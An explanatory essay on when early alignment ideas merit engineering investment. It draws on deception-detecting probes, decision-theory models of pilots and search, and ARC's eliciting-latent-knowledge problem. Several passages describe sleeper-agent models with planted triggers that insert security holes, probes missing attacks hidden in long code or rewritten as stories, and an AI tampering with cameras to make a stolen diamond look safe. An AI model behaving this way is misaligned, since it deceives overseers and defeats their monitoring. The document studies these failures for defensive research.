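# Judging when an early alignment idea is ready for engineering investment

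## What it means for an alignment idea to be ready for engineering

AI alignment researchers look for ways to make AI systems do what people intend, including systems more capable than any that exist now. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an announcement from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), adds that the systems should do no incidental damage and that people should stay able to supervise and control them. Methods that work on today's models may not work on later ones, and nobody can experiment on a model that does not exist yet, so a good deal of alignment research begins as argument on paper.

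A conceptual proposal is an alignment idea that has an argument or a problem statement but no working method. The following example is adapted from *Probes catch sleeper agents*, an April 2024 research note from the AI company Anthropic. A model probably cannot deceive its users without representing the deception somewhere in its internal computation. A monitor that reads this computation could therefore catch the deception even when every visible answer looks fine.

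Using a monitor that reads numbers inside a model to detect deception is a plausible idea, but it is not yet specific enough for an engineer to build. Someone must first decide which numbers the monitor should read, what counts as deception, and how many false alarms are tolerable. Operationalising an idea means answering such questions until there is a procedure with defined inputs, outputs and a measure of success. Some ideas are much harder to operationalise, such as eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting a model to report what it knows when humans cannot check the answer.

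An alignment idea is ready for engineering roughly when someone can say what engineers would build next and which results would count against the idea. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, uses "conceptual research" for work that experiments and formal methods cannot easily evaluate. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* explains why this matters to funders. Experimental alignment work looks like normal science, which humanity has a decent record of judging. Conceptual work is checked mainly by people thinking about it, which is a comparatively weak check.

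### The vocabulary of a test

Activations are the numbers a neural network computes internally while processing an input. A large model produces thousands for every token (a word or piece of a word), but suppose a prompt yields only three: 2, −1 and 0.5. A linear probe is a simple classifier that compares a weighted sum of activations with a threshold. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 2 and a threshold of 2, the prompt scores 2 − 0.5 + 1 = 2.5, so the probe flags it. Training the probe means finding weights that give high scores to, say, harmful requests and low scores to harmless ones. The monitored model computes its activations anyway, so running the probe takes very little extra compute.

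AUROC scores a detector without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. If two harmful prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.1, the harmful prompt scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0.

Data are out of distribution when nothing of their kind appeared in the training data. For a probe trained on short questions, an entire code repository pasted in by a user is out of distribution. A baseline is the simplest existing method for a task, which a new method should beat. For a probe, the obvious baseline is a second language model prompted to read the conversation and judge it.

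A proxy task is a measurable task that stands in for the real goal, which nobody can measure yet. For example, catching a deception that researchers planted in a current model is a proxy task for catching deception in future, more capable models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a December 2025 statement by the Google DeepMind team that studies model internals, suggests checking a proxy by asking whether success on it would change your mind about progress towards the goal. The team's example of a proxy going wrong is a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie now. This detector would score very well on its benchmark but miss strategic deception.

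### Five stages

An alignment idea on its way to practical use passes through five stages, and different evidence moves it out of each.

1. Informal idea: an argument that something might work. It moves on when someone can name a quantity to measure and a result that would embarrass the argument.
2. Precise statement: a claim with defined inputs, outputs and measure of success. It moves on when someone finds or builds a system on which to check it.
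3. Toy test: an experiment on a small or artificial system in which the right answer is known. It moves on when the method works there and control experiments rule out the boring explanations.
4. Prototype on real models. It moves on when the method beats the baseline, or comes close at much lower cost, on out-of-distribution data and at an error rate that users could live with.
5. Use in developing or monitoring models. Here the evidence comes from live traffic, and it can send the idea back a stage or two.

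*From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013) described a coarser version of this sequence. It was published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others turned part of the question into mathematics, and engineers then wrote software that infers causes from data in seconds. MIRI warned that people tend to leave something out when they turn a question into mathematics. The result can be a precise statement of slightly the wrong problem. For example, some sophisticated thinkers took Solomonoff induction, a formal rule for predicting from data, to be a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience, but MIRI holds that it falls short for fairly subtle reasons.

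The deception monitor shows how little work the early stages can take. Anthropic had already built "sleeper agents", models that write sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023 and insert security holes when it gives 2024. The researchers had planted the trigger themselves, so they knew whether each prompt contained it. Their precise claim started from two short texts in which an AI, asked whether it is helpful, answers "no" in one and "yes" in the other. Subtracting the activations at the last token of one text from those of the other gives a direction, and prompts that set off the bad behaviour should lie further along it than prompts that do not.

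The procedure achieved an AUROC of 0.993 on the model with the hidden trigger. It separated nothing on the ordinary Claude 2 model, which had no trigger, as it should. But when the researchers tried 1,000 random directions on the triggered model, most did badly and the best reached 0.953. The trigger evidently left a very strong signal in the activations, and Anthropic cautioned that this strength might be an artefact of how the researchers had implanted the trigger. It remained unclear whether a model that became deceptive on its own would carry any such signal.

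Researchers then built prototypes with a different target. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B, a large openly available model, to spot conversations that could lead to serious real-world harm. The training examples were synthetic, but the test data came from other sources and included medical notes and conversations about mental health. The probes performed roughly as well as medium-sized language models used as monitors, with about a millionth of the computation. By January 2026 probes had reached the fifth stage, which *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes. In that work, Google DeepMind researchers changed the target again, to requests for help with cyberattacks.

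Probing became ready for engineering as a technique, but the original claim about it did not. The fact that probes can recognise a request for hacking help is poor evidence that they would catch a model deceiving of its own accord. Whether probing is ready therefore depends on which claim is meant.

### Building to learn and building to deploy

Engineering can test whether an alignment idea works or deploy one that does. An idea may be ready to test but still years from deployment, and figures that justify testing it can be mistaken for evidence that it is ready to deploy.

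The best probe that McKenzie and colleagues trained had a mean AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. With the threshold set so that only 1% of ordinary conversations raised an alarm, it caught 43% of the high-stakes ones, against 55% for the best language-model baseline. At those rates, in a service that handles a million conversations a day, 1,000 of them high-stakes, the probe would catch 430 of the high-stakes conversations and flag 9,990 ordinary ones, so about 96% of its flags would be false. The experiment was a success, but McKenzie and colleagues concluded that neither the probes nor most of the baselines could be used alone where a false alarm directly affects a user, though a probe could serve as a low-compute first filter that passes doubtful cases to a slower judge.

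Detectors with a good AUROC are often not usable in practice. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) describes a deployed classifier with an AUROC of 0.94 that catches only 30% of harmful prompts at a 1% false-alarm rate. Because this problem is common, the paper recommends always reporting both AUROC and the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate.

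Deployment also brings in data that experimenters didn't think to include. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) found that a plain linear probe missed 13.69% of short attack prompts but 99.13% of attacks buried in long stretches of code. The probe averages its score over the whole prompt, so a brief harmful request has little effect on the result. Training directly on long prompts fixed the problem but made training 22 times as expensive. The team instead redesigned the probe to score short windows of text and keep the highest score, which cut the misses on long attacks to about 3% without any long training data. The redesigned probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories.

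Google put probes into user-facing versions of Gemini. Deciding whether a method is ready to deploy partly means deciding how much each kind of error matters. Kramár and colleagues had to make that decision to choose a threshold, and they counted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. An experimenter can instead publish the trade-offs across a range of thresholds and leave the choice to someone else.

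One team's deployment of an idea does not show that the idea is ready for another team to use. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports that a threshold set on one dataset does not carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, its probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign prompts that sounded harmful.

### Two errors

A decision about whether to assign engineers to an idea can go wrong by committing them to one that is still undefined or wrong, or by leaving a testable idea untested.

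A team that builds too early may not notice its mistake, because engineers are good at improving whatever metric they have. Google DeepMind says that in its 2024 work on sparse autoencoders, a method for breaking activations into readable parts, the team lowered the method's approximation error without knowing how useful a lower error was.

Waiting too long leaves less evidence than building too early, because nobody writes a post-mortem of an experiment that nobody ran. A reasonable delay can also look like this error. Linear probes date from 2016, and Anthropic's detector, built eight years later, needed only two lines of text, but the toy test also needed a language model with a known hidden behaviour, which Anthropic had to build. For questions where even the best available proxy tasks are very limited, Google DeepMind usually advises waiting for more capable models. Waiting becomes an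 error once a fair test exists and someone has the resources to run it. How much harm it then does, compared with building too early, depends on the resources the test requires and the time left to use the answer.

### Who decides, and what they risk

Research leads at AI companies decide with the fewest formalities. Their scarce resource is people. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) puts safety teams at under 5% of staff at each of the five large Western companies it compares. An engineer assigned to a bad project is unavailable for a good one, but leads can reverse their decisions quickly. Google DeepMind's team, for example, aims to spend two weeks on open-ended exploration, then look for a proxy task to validate what it found, and move on if there is none.

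The director of a research nonprofit usually has less room for error. Grants for a single project often last between six months and two years, so a director who backs one undefined idea may run out of money with nothing to show the next funder. But caution also has a downside for a small organisation, which may exist to work on ideas that companies will not pursue.

Public funders have to defend their choices, so they write down criteria. AISI's *How to apply* asks for a well-defined problem, a feasible plan with clear objectives and methods, novelty, usable outputs and a team likely to deliver. From more than 800 applications, AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60 in a £27 million programme. It pays monthly in arrears against milestone reports, which limits the loss on a project that stalls. The danger is that these criteria exclude good ideas that are still informal, because such ideas are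 hard to present with defined methods and expected results. Only shortlisted applicants had four weeks of work with an assigned research sponsor, which helped them sharpen their plans. Rejected applicants may not get another chance soon, because AISI's *The Alignment Project* lists applications as closed and a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely.

Philanthropic funders can back more unusual ideas, but they are still selective. In *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025), Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, offered roughly $40 million across 21 research areas but set a high bar for conceptual work and for new "moonshots" aimed at superintelligent systems. It also expected many current techniques to fail as AI outgrows human ability, and acknowledged that fundamental research often takes years or decades to become useful. These views are hard to reconcile with the high bar, because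 the work that most needs an early start faces the strictest test. The funder also says that its priorities lean towards areas its evaluators already know.

All of these people have to choose before the evidence is available, and researchers call the skill this takes "research taste". Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, in *My research process*, defines it broadly as the intuition and judgement that guide open-ended decisions throughout a project, from picking the problem to telling a real anomaly from noise. For funding decisions, the relevant part is judging which work will succeed. Nanda thinks people learn taste slowly because they get so little feedback. An experiment may give results within hours, but finding out whether a research idea was good can take months. Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, makes the same point in *Research Taste Exercises* and suggests asking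 a mentor to rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10 as a quicker substitute for testing them.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked experienced researchers to compare pairs of AI safety proposals. The researchers discussed their disagreements before settling their scores, and the benchmark kept only judgements they held with strong confidence. Even then, estimated agreement was 77%, compared with 50% by chance. Anthropic's model Fable 5 matched the human preference 60% of the time. Because the benchmark measures agreement with researchers' preferences, even a perfect score would not show whether the preferred projects succeed.

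## Weighing the cost of building too early against the cost of waiting

Whoever holds the budget for an early alignment idea can have the team build the full system now, run a pilot (a small test whose result decides whether to build), or keep thinking until the idea is clearer. They can also drop the idea, which is worth zero. Decision theorists compare such options by expected value, which is the sum of each outcome's payoff times its probability, minus the costs.

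Let p be the chance that the idea works, V the payoff if it does, and C the cost of building it. A pilot costs k. It passes a fraction s of the ideas that work and a fraction f of those that don't.

- Build now: p × V − C
- Pilot first: p × s × (V − C) − (1 − p) × f × C − k
- Keep thinking: the expected value of the best option available afterwards, minus the cost of the thinking

In the pilot formula, the team gains V − C when a good idea passes, wastes C when a bad idea passes, and spends k either way.

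Suppose, as an illustration, that an idea works with probability 0.1, building it costs 10 and success is worth 150. Building now has an expected value of 15 − 10 = 5. A pilot that costs 1 and passes 80% of good ideas and 20% of bad ones raises the expected value to 11.2 − 1.8 − 1 = 8.4. The pilot saves 7.2 on average by preventing most of the wasted building. It also rejects one good idea in five, which loses 2.8 on average. After subtracting that loss and the cost of the pilot, the net gain is 3.4.

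The value of information is how much better a decision turns out, on average, because of what someone learned before making it. For this pilot it is 4.4, before subtracting the pilot's cost. A perfect test would be worth 9, so no pilot of this idea is worth running if it costs more than that.

Information that cannot change the decision is worth nothing. Suppose the pilot passes 70% of bad ideas instead of 20%. The value of running the pilot first falls to 3.9, which is less than the value of building now. An idea that failed this pilot would still have a 6.9% chance of working, and 6.9% of 150 is slightly more than the 10 that building costs. A sensible team would therefore build whatever the result, so it should not pay for the pilot.

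Thinking can be valuable to this decision for the same reason, but only if it changes the odds, the costs or the available tests. If a month of thought turns the weak pilot into the good one, perhaps by finding a control experiment that bad ideas fail, the value of the best available option rises from 5 to 8.4, so the month is worth up to 3.4.

### How much the answer depends on the guesses

A rough estimate of an early alignment idea's chance of working is enough for this choice, even though nobody can say whether that chance is 6% or 12%. With the other numbers fixed and the good pilot available, piloting is the best option for any chance between about 3% and 19%. Below that range the team should drop the idea, and above it the team should build straight away. An idea with a 5% chance would lose 2.5 on average if the team built it now, but is worth 2.7 with a pilot first. If an idea that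 started at 10% passes its pilot, its chance rises to 31%, so a second pilot of the same quality would not be worth running.

Roberts and Weitzman (1981), in *Funding Criteria for Research, Development, and Exploration Projects*, worked out a more general version. They modeled projects with many stages, each of which costs money and reveals more about the final benefit. The funder can stop at any point. If the benefit follows a bell curve and uncertainty about it shrinks in proportion to the cost still to come, a funder should continue even when the expected benefit is negative, provided that the benefit's standard deviation is more than about 1.25 times the expected remaining cost. For example, drilling an oil field may lose money on average, but a seismographic test is cheap, and the company can use it to find out whether this field is worth drilling.

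This argument works only if the funder stops bad projects. Roberts and Weitzman point out that without the option to stop, the rule goes back to comparing expected benefit with the expected cost of finishing. A funder who has never cancelled a project should not use the value of information to justify one that is unlikely to succeed.

Delay weakens the case for a pilot. In the illustrative example, each 10% of the payoff lost during the pilot lowers the pilot's value by 1.2, and the good pilot stops being worthwhile once the loss exceeds about 28%. If an idea would lose its usefulness steadily over one year, a pilot lasting three and a half months would be too slow. If the decline would take ten years, the team could spend more than two years on the pilot.

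Lower engineering costs also favour building at once, and AI agents are pushing the cost of experiments down. If building costs 2 instead of 10, building at once is worth 13 and the pilot route is worth 10.5, or 11.5 if the pilot is free. A team that follows the pilot's result gives up one good idea in five, and at this lower building cost it saves very little by avoiding the bad ones. Building at once is the better choice when building costs less than about 5.4.

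### Hidden costs of building early

The model measures engineering in money, but alignment teams are usually short of people. If counting the better work those people could have done raises the cost of building from 10 to 15, building now is worth nothing, while the pilot route is still worth 7.1. Cheaper code helps less than it seems, because the scarcest people are often those who can interpret the results.

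Early building can also lock a field into one method. Once researchers share tools and benchmarks for a method, the next paper on it is much easier to write than the first paper on an alternative. *The Field of AI Alignment* makes a broader complaint, comparing most AI safety researchers to the drunk who looks for his lost keys under a streetlight because that is where the light is. It argues that they work on easy problems instead of the ones that plausibly decide whether humanity survives. That claim is hard to verify, since people disagree about which problems those are, but researchers do have an incentive to choose buildable projects, which produce results to show a funder whether or not they address the hard part.

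False assurance may be the most serious harm in safety work. The model assumes that a bad idea wastes the cost of building it and does no other harm. But a bad deception monitor could do a lot of harm if people trust it and deploy an AI system they would otherwise have held back. If every bad idea that gets built does additional damage of 5.6, building now is worth nothing and the pilot route is worth 7.4. However, the pilot protects the team only if it can catch the relevant mistake. When the pilot and the finished system share a misleading proxy, as can happen with sparse autoencoders scored on how accurately they reconstruct activations, passing the pilot only makes people more confident in the error.

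### Hidden costs of waiting

Some problems appear only when someone runs the system, as happened with the Gemini probes and long prompts. A careful theorist might have guessed that long prompts would cause trouble, but probably not how much. A team that keeps theorizing instead of building doesn't get these corrections, and its theory may become more elaborate without becoming more accurate.

Waiting also risks missing the period when an idea would help. A monitor designed for one kind of model may lack the input it needs if developers switch to another kind. Or developers may have to choose safeguards before the research is finished.

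In his 2014 paper *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk*, the philosopher Toby Ord made a general case for waiting. People see distant problems poorly, so early work may address the wrong risk, address the right risk in the wrong way, or duplicate what others would have done anyway. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But work that sets a field's direction or brings in more people could be worth ten times as much if done early.

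However, Ord allowed that early technical work can be worthwhile if it shows whether a risk is credible or which part of it to study, as a good pilot does. Ord also noted that some research has to happen in sequence, just as builders must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next, so adding staff at the end cannot make up for a late start. Ord was least sure of this consideration, and the business examples suggested a lead time of only a couple of years.

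Ord's argument also assumed that most of the risk was 25 to 35 years away. He based this on a survey of experts whose median date for a 50% chance of roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among the leading researchers. Twelve years have since passed. As the time left shrinks, the problem becomes easier to see and there is less time for work that must be done in sequence, so the same reasoning now supports more direct research than it did in 2014.

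A newer reason to wait is the hope that AI systems will soon do alignment research themselves. Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* takes this hope seriously but lists practical ways it could fail. There may be too little time to do enough work even with capable AI assistance, or too little data, or developers may not commit enough compute, money and staff. Someone who postpones a project for this reason is betting that future developers will set aside the time and resources for it.

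### Steinhardt's rule: seek the most information per hour

The three-option model treats an idea as a single gamble, but most projects have several parts that must all work. *Research as a stochastic decision process* (2018), by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt, recommends starting with whatever gives the most information per unit of time. Steinhardt used to start with the easy parts, and would often reach the hard part, find a fundamental obstacle and have to scrap the whole plan. Starting with the hardest part isn't always right either, because it may be slow and laborious but almost certain to succeed.

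For example, suppose a detailed calculation would take 12 hours and has a 90% chance of success, while an unfamiliar step would take 2 hours and has a 65% chance. Trying the unfamiliar step first gives a 35% chance of avoiding the 12-hour calculation, which saves 4.2 hours on average. Trying the calculation first gives a 10% chance of avoiding the 2-hour step, which saves only 12 minutes on average, so the unfamiliar step should come first.

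When there are many parts, Steinhardt ranks them by failure rate, which is ln(1/q) ÷ T for a part that takes time T and succeeds with probability q. The unfamiliar step has a failure rate of about 0.22 per hour, and the calculation about 0.009. In closer cases the two methods can give different rankings, because the failure rate is for problems that can appear partway through a task and the simpler method is for problems that appear only at the end. Steinhardt admits that the probabilities are made up and that real ones are hard to estimate.

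Researchers gain more by gathering quick evidence about every part of a system before finishing any of them. One way is to measure a ceiling, the result the system gets when given help it wouldn't have in practice. For example, they could train a deception probe on labelled examples of the exact deception they will test it on. If the probe still fails, the design probably won't work, and they have avoided building a proper training set for it. A success would show only that the activations contain some usable signal.

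In alignment, the most important part of a project often can't be tested yet. Experiments on current models provide little evidence about whether spontaneous deception leaves a readable signal, so work on that question appears to yield almost no information per hour. Researchers can answer questions about a trigger they planted themselves by the end of the day, so a team that applied Steinhardt's rule mechanically would study planted triggers indefinitely. Steinhardt means information about whether the whole project can succeed, which is the right standard, but applying it requires judging how much a result about planted triggers bears on spontaneous deception, and the rule doesn't help with that.

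Failures can also mislead. Steinhardt warns that a failed experiment usually rules out one implementation, perhaps 0.1% of the possible ones, rather than the whole approach. In the illustrative model, s, the share of good ideas that pass, may therefore be much lower than the team thinks. If a clumsy implementation lets only half of the good ideas through, the pilot route is worth 4.2 and building now is better. Steinhardt wants a solid argument for why an approach cannot work before abandoning it. A stopping rule, a result agreed in advance that would end or redirect a project, should therefore require the team to find out why a pilot failed.

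### Weitzman's rule: try the long shot first

Funders usually have several ideas to choose from. *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative* (Weitzman, 1979) models such a choice as a set of closed boxes. The searcher pays a fee to open a box and see the reward inside, and finally keeps only the best reward found. Each box has a reservation price, which is the sure reward that would leave the searcher indifferent between taking it and opening the box. The best strategy is to open boxes in descending order of reservation price and stop once the best reward found exceeds the reservation price of every box still closed.

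For an idea that either works or fails, the reservation price is V − C/p. For the example idea, this is 150 − 10/0.1 = 50, so the idea is worth trying unless the team already has a method worth more than 50.

Weitzman's example has two ways to make a product more cheaply. The alpha process costs 15 to develop and will save either 100 or 55, with equal probability. The omega process costs 20 and has a 20% chance of saving 240, but otherwise saves nothing. Ignoring the time that development takes, alpha alone is worth 62.5 and omega alone only 28. Yet omega's reservation price is 140 and alpha's is 70, so the company should develop omega first. That plan is worth 78, against 75 for starting with alpha, because the company avoids paying for alpha if omega succeeds and can still develop it if omega fails.

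This argument supports trying some alignment ideas that are unlikely to work early on, but it depends on having time to try the others afterwards. Weitzman notes that if the company could develop only one process, it should choose alpha. An alignment team that can finish only one project before its company trains the next model is in the same position and should usually choose the safer idea.

The rule also needs a reward for each box, and nobody can measure the payoff of reducing the risk from future AI. A large enough guess makes almost any idea look worth building. In the illustrative example, building now beats the pilot once the payoff exceeds 320. When several proposals address the same problem, one sensible solution is to assume that they would all be equally valuable if they worked. The rule then simplifies to trying the idea with the highest chance of success per unit of cost. That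 still requires a guess about the odds, but the choice no longer depends on who imagines the largest payoff.

Other assumptions in Weitzman's model fit alignment less well. His searcher keeps only one reward, but developers can combine safeguards, for instance by using a probe to pass doubtful conversations to a slower judge. The searcher also sees exactly what is in an opened box, whereas a team that builds a deception monitor learns only how it performs on the deceptions available for testing. The team may not find out for years whether the monitor catches the ones that matter.

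*Exploit or Explore?* studies laboratories that work out the structures of molecules. In its simulations, the laboratories produced substantially less and earned fewer citations when they did not explore uncertain projects. This is good evidence that exploring can be worthwhile. But each attempt either produced a structure or didn't, so the laboratories could learn from their record which projects deserved more effort. Alignment researchers rarely get such clear feedback.

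Later economists and computer scientists have relaxed some of Weitzman's assumptions. *Recent Developments in Pandora's Box Problem* (Beyhaghi and Cai, 2023) reports that a version of the rule still works when inspection happens in stages, much like funding a toy test, then a prototype, then a deployment. Each stage gets a new reservation price. The rule is less reliable when the searcher may take a box without opening it, as a team does when it builds without a pilot. *Whether or not to open Pandora's box* (Doval, 2017) showed that this option can change both the best order and the best time to stop. Finding the best plan is then computationally intractable in general, but a searcher who decides in advance which boxes to inspect can still get at least 80% of the best achievable value. A loss of at most 20% is small for a funder whose probabilities are guesses anyway.

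Weitzman assumed that opening one box reveals nothing about the others. Beyhaghi and Cai describe results showing that without this assumption, good plans are hard even to approximate. The assumption often fails for alignment ideas because they share premises. Several kinds of monitor, for example, depend on deception leaving a readable trace in a model's activations. Weitzman suspected that, other things being equal, it is better to open a box whose contents give information about the others. For alignment, this suggests testing a shared premise before building any of the methods that rely on it. The test also deserves stronger controls than a pilot of a single method, because a misleading result would distort decisions about all those methods.

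## Eliciting latent knowledge: a problem statement and its partial tests

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of alignment, published a long report on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), a problem it could not solve. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) analyzes the problem without experiments. Other researchers soon built experiments on parts of it, so the case shows what researchers can learn from each approach.

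### The guarded vault

ARC's example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a building full of sensors and devices. The owner can watch the room through a camera but doesn't know how to operate the devices. The core of the system is a predictor, a neural network that takes recent camera footage and a possible sequence of actions and outputs the video the camera would record next. The system searches through many action sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

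Some sequences of actions produce a video in which the diamond looks safe even though it is gone. The system might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If the actions are too complicated for people to follow, they can judge only by the video. Extra cameras help only until the search finds a plan that makes the diamond look safe on all of them.

A predictor that correctly forecasts the footage from a tampered camera must use information about the tampering somewhere in its computation. This information is the latent knowledge, and saying that the predictor "knows" about the tampering means little more than that it uses this information. ARC wanted to add a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

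People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, such as ones where a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious. To work out what this training might produce, ARC assumed that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. The predictor might have a variable for what occupies each point in space, while people have a single variable for where the diamond is. A reporter that ARC calls the direct translator searches the predictor's variables for the diamond and reports its location in human terms. The human simulator instead takes only the predicted video and the actions, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

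| Situation | In the training data? | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond safe | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obvious theft | Yes | No | No |
| Theft hidden by camera tampering | No | No | Yes |

Both reporters answer every training question correctly, so the honest one scores the same as the human simulator. If the people who label the data make mistakes, the human simulator scores better, because it copies the mistakes.

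### The builder and the breaker

ARC's method is a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where the strategy could produce a bad reporter. The builder can then argue that the situation is implausible or propose another strategy.

One proposal was to have a trusted person operate the vault, try to fool other people and then label the result, since the operator knows about tricks that observers miss. The breaker responded with a reporter that simulates a better observer who checks for every trick a person could think of. This reporter would do well in training but still miss tricks based on physics that no person understands.

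The builder then gave people AI assistants to extend their understanding. But training a neural network may be a much more efficient way to acquire knowledge than anything resembling science, so explaining everything the predictor knows might take far more computation than training it did. ARC wanted a strategy that adds only a little computation to that training. The builder next proposed that people adopt whichever model of the world predicts best, using an automated search to find it. The breaker supposed that the best model has no variable for diamonds, in which case people who adopt it may be unable to label anything except the video itself.

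The game needs no experiments because ARC set a worst-case standard. A strategy fails if it could produce a bad reporter for any plausible predictor, so the breaker can describe one such predictor without showing that real networks contain Bayes nets. The breaker must also argue that the question is straightforward, that the reporter's answer is plainly wrong, and that the model has the information needed to answer correctly. ARC chose this standard because it feared that methods that work on AI of roughly human ability might fail soon afterwards, leaving too little time to develop new ones.

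ARC would consider a strategy "ready to start being tested in practice" if it survived the game on paper. As a pilot, the game requires almost no resources and rejects nearly every strategy, possibly including some that would work on every model built in the next ten years. That is a sensible filter for ARC's goal, but a team that needs a safeguard for its next model would lose good ideas by using it.

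In early 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s *Prizes for ELK proposals* offered members of the public $5,000 to $50,000 for a strategy that could handle every counterexample published so far. The contest drew 197 proposals, and ARC's *ELK prize results* announced 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions, for a total of $274,000. Several entries contained ideas new to ARC, but most explored approaches it had already considered, and it published counterexamples to all the main families of proposals.

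The most common prizewinning idea was to reward a reporter when a second AI can use its answers, most often to work out the predictor's activations. An honest reporter's answers carry information about the real room, while a human simulator's carry only what the video shows. ARC objected that a reporter could earn this reward by hiding information in its phrasing, or in made-up answers to questions nobody can check, such as what is happening on the dark side of the Moon.

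After the contest, the Alignment Research Center's work became more theoretical, as it looked for a formal account of when it is reasonable to presume quantities are independent.

### Looking for truth without labels

Experimenters took up the narrower question of whether the activations of existing models contain a usable signal of truth. In *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) kept ARC's condition that nobody can label the questions that matter. Instead of labels, their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), uses the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. They expected few other things that a model represents to have this structure.

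The procedure turns each yes-no question into two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and collects the model's activations for both. It subtracts the average activation of each group, to reduce the effect of the final word itself. It then trains a linear probe that outputs p⁺, the probability that the "Yes" text is true, and p⁻, the same for the "No" text. The loss for each question is

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

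and training minimises the average over all questions. The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second stops the probe from settling on 0.5 for everything. A probe that outputs 0.9 and 0.2 has a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while 0.5 and 0.5 gives 0 + 0.25 = 0.25.

Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. Another test, closer to ELK, began the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This lowered the accuracy of one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS still reached 83.8% using the model's activations. It looked as if the activations still held the correct answer when the output was false. However, the misleading prompts had little effect on most of the other models, so this evidence comes largely from UnifiedQA.

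A year later, *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proved that the loss isn't specific to truth. For any yes-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter k, a probe can output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 when it doesn't. The probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller one is always 0, so the loss is 0, the lowest possible value.

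The proof shows that such probes exist but not that training finds them, so Farquhar and colleagues also ran experiments. They added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. CCS and two other unsupervised methods then did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones, and many of the CCS probes perfectly separated prompts ending in "Banana" from those ending in "Shed". When the prompt instead included the opinion of a character named Alice, the probes predicted that opinion. The team cautions that a probe could get this result just by detecting whether two words in the prompt match. But in another experiment, the prompt gave only examples of Alice answering questions about companies wrongly because she disliked capitalism, and almost half of the CCS probes predicted her wrong answers on new examples.

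A probe that reports what Alice believes is close to ARC's human simulator. Farquhar and colleagues expect later methods to have the same problem as CCS, because capable models will probably represent many people's beliefs, and those beliefs will satisfy the same consistency conditions as the model's own knowledge. The proof is only a line of algebra, so a round of ARC's game might have revealed the flaw before anyone trained a probe. But the game would not have shown which features the method picks up in practice, or that a standard statistical technique with no consistency condition makes similar predictions.

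### Models that answer wrongly on cue

A fair test of ELK needs a model that has the right answer internally but outputs a wrong one, and the researchers have to know both. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, made such models by fine-tuning existing ones. A quirky model answers correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and follows a flawed rule when the name Bob appears. In the addition task with Bob, the model accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so 23 + 14 = 47 counts as true and 23 + 14 = 37 as false. With 12 datasets and eight base models, the team produced 96 quirky models.

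"Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models" tests linear probes on models finetuned to make systematic errors when the prompt mentions Bob, but not when it mentions Alice. The probes were trained on Alice's easiest questions and tested on Bob's hardest ones, to imitate a situation in which people can label only easy cases and the model's output is unreliable on the hard ones. A probe trained to follow Bob had an AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's prompts had 0.87. The best probe reached 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap. Without the jump in difficulty, it recovered 89%. CCS, a method that needs no labels, recovered 54%, and only 15% when its training data covered all the questions, even though not needing labels should be an advantage there.

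These results are good evidence that a model can keep the truth available internally while giving false answers. They also depended on choices that a user might get wrong. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answers instead of the correct ones. On one model, Mistral 7B, varying the wording of the prompts lowered CCS from 67% to roughly zero, though the best supervised probe only dropped from 87% to 83%.

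The experiment left out the gap in understanding between people and the model. Its hard questions are the hardest quarter of datasets whose answers the researchers already had. Mallen and colleagues explain that questions beyond human experts would leave them with no correct answers to score against. The models had also learned from ordinary text before anyone taught them Bob's rule, so the probes may have had an easier job than they would on a model that learned to mislead while acquiring its knowledge. (The team also ran anomaly detectors on these models, an approach with its own history.)

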